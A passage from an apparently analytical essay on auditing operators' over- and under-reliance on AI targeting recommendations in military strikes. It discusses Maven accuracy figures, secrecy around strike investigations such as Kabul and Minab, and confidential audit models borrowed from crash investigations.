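Staff accepted an estimated 180 of 580 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 31%. They rejected 600 of 9,420 sound ones, an under-reliance rate of 6%. Because the sample of accepted recommendations contained only six errors, the true over-reliance rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 49%.

This audit would not show what operators would have decided without AI. For targets that staff prepare days ahead, the software could hide its recommendation in a random tenth of cases until the analyst has entered her own judgement. That would bring the two-step experiment into real work at little risk. Withholding the recommendation would be unacceptable for an air defence crew with a minute to decide. For urgent tasks, an armed force could run the AI in the background before fielding it and compare its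 output with what crews did unaided.

Militaries would also need current accuracy figures for both people and machines. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. If their errors were unrelated and each answer were a simple yes or no, the analyst would be right in 78% of disagreements and should usually keep her own answer. Those figures may be out of date, and they measure object recognition in images, so they have little bearing on the Minab case, in which the error was in a database.

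Reviewers should report a case separately, instead of counting it as correct, if they disagree about it or if nobody can learn who was inside a destroyed building.

### Secrecy and liability

Much of this information would be secret. The number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven aided remains classified, according to Shabibi. Commanders have a legitimate reason to keep some of this information secret, because an enemy who knew which errors operators tend to miss could try to cause those errors.

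But secrecy also protects institutions from embarrassment. After a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other people in 2021, investigators finished their report within days, but the Pentagon released only one page of findings. The rest came out in 2023 after a lawsuit by The New York Times, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hegseth vows thorough probe of school strike that Trump blamed on Iran*. In the Minab case, the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon is also ending its public reports on weapons testing, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

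People also have reason to avoid detailed logs because they could be held liable. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. An officer whose log shows a 20-second approval might fear prosecution, and a software company might fear a record that its product failed to raise a warning.

Military crash investigations offer a partial model for auditing reliance on AI. After an aircraft crash, US services can run a safety investigation separately from the legal one, and witnesses in the safety investigation may speak under a promise of confidentiality. AI audits could work similarly, with one team studying patterns of reliance while prosecutors gather their own evidence about possible crimes. Auditors with security clearances could then publish the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance without revealing targets, operators or the software's specific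 weaknesses.
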